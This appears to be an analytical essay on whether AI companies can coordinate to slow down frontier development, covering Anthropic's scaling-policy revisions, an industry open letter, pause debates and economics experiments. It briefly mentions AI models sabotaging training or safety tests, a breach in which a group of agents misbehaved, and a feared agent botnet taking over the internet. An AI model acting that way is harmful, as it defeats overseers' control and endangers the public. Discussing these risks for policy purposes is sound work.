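Suppose the company thinks its rival will take care with probability p. Its average payoff is then 10p − 4(1 − p) if it takes care and 8p + 2(1 − p) if it cuts corners, so it should take care if p is above 75 percent. If a free testing tool raised the payoff for taking care alone from −4 to 0, p would only need to be above 50 percent. But if the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival were 12 instead of 8, the company would cut corners however much it trusted the rival.

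Dasdan is more pessimistic and argues that AI development meets all five conditions for a lasting coordination failure. There are many independent actors, and each can make choices that harm the others. Each does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone held back. Nobody can easily enforce an agreement. Dasdan also argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, partly because the same systems have civilian and military uses and outsiders struggle to verify what a developer is doing. The paper's example of the pressure to race is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

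Countries at war are a poor comparison for companies that share a government and a court system. Dasdan also treats the choice as all or nothing, but a company can slow down a little, for example by delaying a model by a month. The most doubtful of the five conditions is that racing is always better, since some companies might slow down if they were sure their rivals would too. Companies rarely have to reveal what they would do, but Anthropic has written down what it intends to do in several situations.

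### Anthropic's policy of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left most of the higher levels for later. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

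Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards sooner and that other companies would copy it. It also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would then persuade competitors and governments to act too. Anthropic already expected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to put in place alone, and it hoped governments would be ready to help by the time they were needed.

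The first two hopes came true to a fair degree. Anthropic developed better filters to meet its ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's original one. By early 2026, 11 other companies had done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

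The thresholds were less persuasive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic introduced the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking everyone else to do the same. Governments also acted more slowly than the company had hoped.

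### Two lists in place of one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the policy's earlier design on February 24, 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

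The company now keeps separate lists of what it plans to do whatever others do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters and bug bounties | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe, by using the model or stealing it |
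| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and give policymakers proposals for detecting such threats early | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training or safety testing of later models | Publish what its models can do, how it monitors them and how large the risk is | Make a strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier |
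| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Research new forms of security, log all critical development work, test models' behaviour and publish results for outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own industry standard in the first and third rows. It makes no such forecast for the other two, and says it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI as advanced as that in the last row. The split between individual and coordinated protections therefore matters most for the most capable models.

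Two new kinds of document go with the lists. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic may miss without breaking a commitment. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and why it considers the risk justified. If it goes ahead partly because competitors' models would be dangerous anyway, it must describe those competitors in the report and say what it has done to promote regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve that report.

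### Security against states

Protecting model weights is an individual protection at all but the highest level of security. The research organisation RAND describes five security levels, the top two of which address attacks by states. The fifth is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and says that reaching it will probably take help from the national security community, as Anthropic notes. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth level.

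Cooperation could also lower the level of security each company needs. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers in a credible safety regime would not have to protect their model weights from one another, only from the strongest attacker outside the regime. If a powerful state joined, every member could manage with weaker security. Weakening security would be a mistake if that state kept stealing weights after it joined, so the regime would need a way to detect theft by its members.

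### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 contains three conditional commitments. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which in that version meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
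| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise fits the race model, in which a team with a large lead can be careful and still win. The second is what a company in an assurance problem would offer. Neither promise requires Anthropic to wait if it is level with several competitors and one of them is careless, which is also when the race model predicts the fewest precautions.

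Even the delays Anthropic has promised require "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, or "strong evidence" that every close competitor is safe. That evidence may not exist, and Anthropic admits that it will often know too little to tell. Rivals keep some of their best models private, so the promises would be worth more if outsiders could inspect every company's models and safeguards.

In April, Anthropic said in version 3.1 of its policy that it might pause in other cases too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, says in its appendix that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even if none of the three situations applied. This leaves the decision to Anthropic, so competitors can't count on a pause.

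Other revisions changed who checks the company and when the promises apply. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers. Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to models that can stand in for scarce experts. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, as earlier versions promised.

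Anthropic also changed its definition of a highly capable model. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic says this threshold has been hard to define. Since the first two promises depend on this definition, each revision changes when Anthropic would have to delay.

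### Broken promise or honest correction?

Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to mean that the company would stop even if others did not. When version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause, some critics concluded that Anthropic's promises were worth little, and others complained that the company had let the promise look firmer than it was.

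The old policy had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened it to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the pause was binding.

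Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and had pushed for it for about a year, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but he denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main aim of such policies. He objects to the old policy mainly because he thinks it distorted the company's judgment. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. The safeguards would then have had to withstand attacks by states, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. This put staff under enormous pressure to find that a model fell below the threshold. Karnofsky felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't think staff made unreasonable decisions.

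Karnofsky also doubts that stopping alone would have made others listen. A company may become unable to prove that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. He expects a company that paused in between would look alarmist, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody can define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

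He goes further than Anthropic's collective action argument and denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. His reason is that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, but that would be true in any prisoner's dilemma. His argument is stronger if those companies would also refuse to slow down together, perhaps because they are behind or don't believe in the danger. Promises from the others would then not persuade them, so an agreement would have to bind them by law or work without them.

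The distortion argument is persuasive about the old policy, but it doesn't show that a pause should have no trigger. If a company is tempted to misjudge its own models, someone else could judge them. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Anthropic replies that no established organisations do this work yet and that it is trying out reviews before they are required.

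Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought the company gave up less than it seemed to. They think openly dropping the promise to pause was better than the alternatives of keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and then using the escape clause. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and note that the company did not weaken any existing safeguard.

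Williams and Freund still think the policy change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, the company started from strong safeguards and could relax them if others fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. A pause would also have been a much more convincing warning than a report in which the company admits high risk and defends going ahead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Their overall verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how its competitors respond.

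### "Pacing the Frontier"

Five months later, employees of competing companies made the collective action argument together in "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results, and said that competition pressured every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

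The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. It included 533 employees from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. According to Willison, the total had reached 1,224 by the next day and later rose to 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count in which about 10 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind had signed. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

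Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said that AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

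One reason to ask a government is that the companies wanted a neutral party to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at once, according to experts who spoke to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The US government had already shown that it could delay individual companies. That summer, export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan writes that these restrictions had few rules and little transparency, and they didn't set a common pace for the industry.

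Seventy signatories added public comments, and they disagreed about a great deal:

| Question | One view | Another view |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pace already too fast? | David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path without a negotiated slowdown soon | Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet |
| Would a joint slowdown do harm? | Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees nothing to lose | Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good |
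| Who should act first? | John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily | Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now |
| What about other countries? | Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China | Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the US to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |

Some supporters worried about the proposed remedy as well as the AI race. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI pointed out that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work out of public view. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, wasn't sure that automated research was the right thing to pace.

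These people could all sign because the statement asked only for the option to slow down. thezvi thinks the vague wording was necessary to get so many prominent people to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the statement understated the risk of human extinction. He also doubted that security measures and oversight, two of the things a slowdown was meant to allow time for, could restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself.

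Signing the statement was far easier than slowing down would be, and a company that wanted its rivals to slow down while it carried on could have endorsed the same text. The statement is still good evidence that many senior people at competing companies fear the race and know that others do too, which matters if they face an assurance problem. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote in his comment that coordination becomes possible once people in the US, China and the various companies see that the others also want to slow down.

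## Can one company's restraint bring others along?

A protection that needs many adopters still needs a first one. The company that goes first gets little of the benefit and may lose business to competitors, so its sacrifice pays off mainly if it changes what they do. It could do so in three ways:

| What the first company does | What may change for its rivals | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that a practice is affordable | Their estimate of what it costs | The practice really is expensive |
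| Uses the practice to attract staff and customers | What they lose by not adopting it | Few recruits or customers notice or care |
| Signals that it is willing to cooperate | Their confidence that it will do its part | They would rather race anyway |

The first two routes can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a rival expects a practice to cost it $20 million a year and to save it $12 million in accidents. It will adopt the practice if a competitor shows that the real cost is $10 million, or if it would otherwise lose recruits worth $10 million. The third route works only in an assurance problem, where the rival would like to adopt the practice but doubts that others will.

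A signal also has to be hard to fake. Suppose a company is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to join a slowdown. If every willing company and 80 percent of unwilling ones would sign a statement supporting it, a signature raises the chance that the signer is willing from 50 percent to only 56 percent. If every willing company but only 10 percent of unwilling ones would delay an important training run, a delay raises that chance to 91 percent.

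One act of restraint therefore can't easily work by all three routes. A delay that costs almost nothing shows rivals that they could afford one too, but it is weak evidence of willingness, since an unwilling company might have done the same. A very expensive delay is convincing evidence of willingness, but it also gives rivals a good reason not to copy it.

### Leading by example in the laboratory

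Economists study first movers with public goods games. In a typical game, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so a player who gives one loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20, but any one player would end up with more by keeping their own.

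Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) compared groups whose members all decided at the same time how much to give with groups in which one member gave first and the others saw the amount. Groups with a leader gave more, especially when the leader could exclude a member. But when groups could choose whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one, even though groups with leaders did much better.

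Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) reversed the game, so that players could profit from an activity that harmed everyone else in the group. This setup is closer to an AI race. When a leader set a good example, followers put 13 percent less into the harmful activity on average than players in groups without a leader, a real but small effect.

People may follow a leader's example to return a favour or because they think the leader knows something they don't. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) separated these explanations in a two-player game. Each unit a player gave paid each player 0, 0.75 or 1.5, with equal probability, while a kept unit was worth 1 to its owner. A follower who doesn't know the value expects 0.75 from giving a unit, so keeping it is better. But if an informed leader gives, the follower can rule out 0. The average of the other two values is 1.125, so the follower can expect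 to gain by giving. Even when the value is 0.75, the leader gains by giving if the follower does the same, because the two contributions return 1.5 to the leader. In the experiment, leading raised contributions when only the leader knew the value, but had no effect on the total when both players knew it.

This result suggests that a company's example will most influence people who know less than it does. If a developer holds back a model to its own disadvantage, governments and customers can infer that it sees a serious danger. Its closest competitors learn less because they already have similar models.

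The experiments don't show how large the effect would be among companies. The players risked small sums and could see exactly what the leader had done. A chief executive risks billions of dollars of other people's money and may be unable to tell whether a rival has slowed down. A developer also can't exclude a careless competitor from the market, although a government could.

### Amodei's three steps

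Amodei's September 2026 plan explicitly included a role for the first mover. He wanted to slow down then because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and the Hugging Face breach had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

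He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak to show the faults that matter. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such faults, and he believes another year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has one step that a company can take alone and two that it can't:

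| Step | Who has to take part | Early response |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators in each frontier company | One company can start | OpenAI made the same commitment |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Frontier companies in democracies, with government support | Leaders of rival companies expressed support |
| An agreement that includes authoritarian countries | The US, its allies and China | The US and Chinese leaders rejected the idea |

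The blogger Alberto reports the responses in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the proposal soon after the essay appeared. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The White House later took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

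OpenAI's commitment to evaluators is the best sign that another company followed Anthropic's lead. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, and it made the commitment quickly. But it also had its own reasons, since it was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face breach and had already let outside investigators in. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, because a company can do it and keep training at full speed.

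Even this step was harder to carry out than to promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. If OpenAI copies Anthropic's practice as well as its promise, it may restrict evaluators in the same way.

The second step may be illegal without government help. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict production, and The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the question of whether a joint slowdown would count. It also suggests that the plan may have been an attempt to head off government regulation. That looks less likely since November, when Amodei asked Congress for binding rules and opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further. But the article also gives a good reason to discount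 expressions of support, which is that Musk had also backed a call for a pause in 2023 and the race continued.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei's broader case for going first is that competition can improve safety as well as erode it. He calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a company shows by example that a responsible practice is possible and then relies on "market-like forces" to spread it. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Good practices attract talented staff, which puts pressure on rivals to match them. Published risk analyses also help the public judge the whole industry.

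Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice. When these candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

This is a plausible account of the second route, in which rivals lose something by not adopting a practice. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way and gives no figures, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. thezvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that hardly affected their choice, which would mislead the other company about how much recruits value the practice.

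The spread of safety policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is better evidence, because outsiders can read the policies and check their dates. But a company with such a policy gives up little until one of its models crosses a threshold. Recruits and customers are likely to help most in spreading practices that they can see and that rivals can adopt without giving up much. A slowdown is expensive, and a researcher who wants to work on the most capable models might prefer a company that doesn't slow down.

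Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence when it leads the field, but that staying in the lead speeds the field up. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. thezvi replies that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as to be more careful, and that its safety practices are far from adequate. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can still set an example from second place, though with less force. If so, the need to set an example is a weak reason for staying first.

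### Six weeks without pretraining

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a more costly step, a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model learns its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

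Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from work on making models more capable to teams for security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following them. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller-scale research on new models continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the world may gain much less time than Anthropic loses.

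Dangerous capabilities arrive when the first developer reaches them. A delay at one company therefore makes no difference if a rival would have got there first, and otherwise it can gain no more time than the company's lead over the next developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that continued research shrinks Anthropic's setback from six weeks to three, and that these five futures are equally likely:

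| Who would have arrived first | How much later the first arrival is |
|---|---|
| A rival, by 60 days | 0 days |
| A rival, by 20 days | 0 days |
| Anthropic, by 3 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic, by 20 days | 20 days |
| Anthropic, by 60 days | 21 days |

The median effect is 3 days and the average is about 9. The closer the competitors are, the less time one company's delay can gain. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposes that the US and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

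If the delay directly slows the world's timetable this little, most of its value as pacing would have to come from others following it. Five days after the announcement, no other company had announced a similar delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours, but they proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. It is too early to say that nobody will follow, since a company that wanted to would need time to reorganise its work.

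### How convincing is the delay?

In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* (June 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, dismissed Anthropic's talk of an option to pause as "cost-free" rhetoric that the company would probably never act on. He also noted that it was well timed for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Postponing a training run is harder to dismiss in this way, because the company gives something up.

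However, outsiders can't easily tell how much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The company also decides when it has done enough. The blog applies the same criticism to Anthropic's new rule against using a frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

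Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on October 26, in the document it filed before selling shares. It said there that it had recently postponed pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches presents this as proof that the news was old, but also accepts that Anthropic must have postponed something, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. The filing therefore makes the delay more credible. It also suggests that Anthropic wanted better security for its own sake. If so, the delay is weaker evidence that it would make sacrifices for a joint slowdown.

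The stock market's reaction is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, which might reassure a rival's directors that investors will tolerate some caution. But a large index was adding the shares that day, so many funds had to buy them regardless of the delay. And if investors thought a six-week delay would cost Anthropic nothing, it is weak evidence of how much the company would give up.

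A longer delay earlier in the year may be more informative. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. He said so only months afterwards. Rivals can't respond to a delay they don't know about, so a company that wants others to follow should announce its delays when they begin and let someone check them.

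Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants to restrict its rivals more than to lead them. Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before any frontier company uses a new model to help build the next. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that large companies with many lawyers could shape such rules to keep others out. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in keeping competitors out. But a company facing an assurance problem, willing to hold back if its rivals do too, would also ask for a common rule, so we can't tell from the request alone which motive is stronger.

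### "Against SURA"

Anthropic slowed down but did not stop. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started a dispute about whether a careful company should stop even if it expects its rivals to continue. His essay *Against SURA* opposed a position he called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, quotes his definition, which covers safety-minded companies that stop, employees who resign and countries that ban AI progress on their own, all "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

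Alexander is not against a pause. His dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of an opponent who hears "unilateral" every time a supporter proposes a mutual, enforceable agreement with China. He calls a global pause Plan A and groups the alternatives as Plan C. His argument against SURA runs roughly as follows:

1. Plan A is best, but it will probably fail.
2. Many of the futures that turn out well will therefore depend on Plan C, in which careful companies are ahead and use their lead to make AI safe.
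3. If careful companies and employees stop, less careful ones take the lead.
4. People should therefore work for Plan A without weakening Plan C.

thezvi calls the point about Plan C's importance Alexander's strongest, and accepts that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans. He doesn't think that every person or group must do so. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if all the careful people stopped, but doubts that it suffers when a few more do.

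Alexander thinks resignations remove careful people from places where they could help, while thezvi thinks they obviously work as a warning. According to Alberto, concern about AI safety went mainstream after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, shortly before Amodei's September essay. This suggests that one employee's departure can draw public attention with little harm to a company's safety work, though the timing doesn't prove that the resignation influenced Amodei.

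Much of the disagreement depends on three estimates: the risk of disaster if the careful company continues, the risk if it stops alone, and the chance that others follow. Suppose the risk is 20 percent if the company continues, 30 percent if it stops alone and 5 percent if everyone stops. Stopping then lowers the risk only if the chance that others follow is above 40 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is 28 percent if the company continues, instead of 20, would stop if that chance were above 8 percent.

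Alexander is comparatively optimistic about the careful companies. He puts the overall chance of doom at about 25 percent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90 percent chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. People who share Habryka's view have less to lose by stopping.

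### A pause with an end date

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a pause in which a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments too, but resumes if others don't follow. Its staff move to alignment and product work in the meantime, so the company keeps them and can still earn money.

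If the company can resume, a pause can reduce risk even when others are less likely to follow. Suppose the company in the example above restarts after three months if it is still alone, and the lost ground raises the risk from 20 percent to 22 percent instead of 30. The pause then lowers the risk if the chance that others follow is above about 12 percent, compared with 40 percent for stopping permanently.

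That comparison probably favours Irving's plan too much, because the chance that others follow may not stay the same. A rival that expects the pause to end in three months can wait and take the lead. A rival that wants to slow down but doubts that others will has more reason to respond, since it can point to a real pause and has a deadline for joining it. Irving's plan is therefore well suited to an assurance problem but would do little in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the plan limits how much the careful company loses while finding out which situation it faces.

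A company that pauses alone can also decide for itself which of its teams and experiments must stop, without first negotiating a definition of a pause that fits every competitor. Irving proposes that the company then work with other companies and countries to adapt its definition for wider use.

### Is it right to keep racing?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes it as a plan in which careful companies widen their lead, agree among themselves to pause when AI is about to become really dangerous, devote themselves to making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

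Buterin judges a rule by whether the world would be better if everyone followed it. He thinks Plan C fails this test because nearly every group believes it is the good one. If each group races to stop the bad ones from winning, they end up in the race they all wanted to avoid. He thinks the plan works the same way as an openly nationalistic one, though its tone is more thoughtful.

This objection is also practical, because rivals can see a company accelerate but can't see why. A company that follows Plan C therefore looks much like one that only wants to win, which makes it harder to give the assurance that Plan A needs.

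In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he too prefers a bargain. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

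Pace answers with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels prepare to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second group or arrest it too.

Each analogy assumes an answer to the main question, which is whether a careful company's AI would protect people or endanger them. Ukraine's army protects the country whether or not the invader stops, so Alexander's comparison fits only if the careful company's AI would protect people from a careless one's. Pace's comparison to a second militia, which is a danger in itself, requires the careful company's AI to be dangerous too. People who disagree about how well careful companies can control their systems will find different analogies convincing, so the analogies can't settle that disagreement.

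### Promises to stop if others stop

In March 2026, protesters asked AI companies to promise to stop if all their rivals stopped. Such a promise looks like an easy way to settle the dispute, since any company willing to pause unilaterally should presumably be willing to make it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* says that Hassabis had already informally agreed to something like it, while Anthropic had expressed interest but made no explicit commitment. Alexander thought the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

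Irving denies that conditional promises are easier to obtain. A company can stop its own training runs without judging anyone else, but to keep a conditional promise it has to decide whether its rivals have met the condition, and the evidence will usually be ambiguous. If a rival halts its largest training run but continues smaller experiments, as Anthropic did in November, the company's directors may disagree about whether the rival has paused. The company would then have to give up billions of dollars based on an argument about game theory, and Irving doubts that companies act on evidence of that kind.

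His own plan only partly avoids the difficulty, because the company must still decide after some months whether enough rivals have followed. But by then it has already paused, so its rivals have had a definite action to respond to. Two companies that have only exchanged conditional promises may each wait for the other to stop first, even if both are sincere.

It would help to know whether the companies want what such a promise offers before anyone designs one. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. If Amodei said yes, his objection would be that he lacks assurance that others would pause too, which rivals and governments could try to provide. If he said no, even a fully verified promise from every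 competitor would not persuade him to stop.

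## How do rivals come to adopt a protection together?

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested whether people reach the best outcome of a weakest-link game. Groups of 14 to 16 students played for ten rounds without talking to one another. In each round, each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own.

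| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses 7, everyone earns the most possible and nobody gains by choosing less. In the first round, 31 percent of the students chose 7 and only 2 percent chose 1. But one low choice reduced everybody's earnings, and students who had chosen high numbers began to choose lower ones. By the tenth round, 72 percent chose 1, and all seven groups had fallen to the lowest effort. When two students played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

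Van Huyck and colleagues then removed the charge for effort, and nearly everyone chose 7. When they brought the charge back, the groups of students soon fell to 1 again, although in theory a group that has reached the best equilibrium should stay there after a subsidy or fine ends. A regulator should therefore be wary of withdrawing an incentive as soon as everybody complies.

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) started with pairs and slowly added people until each group had 12. Groups that began with all 12 fell to the lowest effort, as large groups usually do. Several, but not all, of the groups that grew slowly kept a higher effort at full size, provided that the newcomers had seen how the earlier rounds went.

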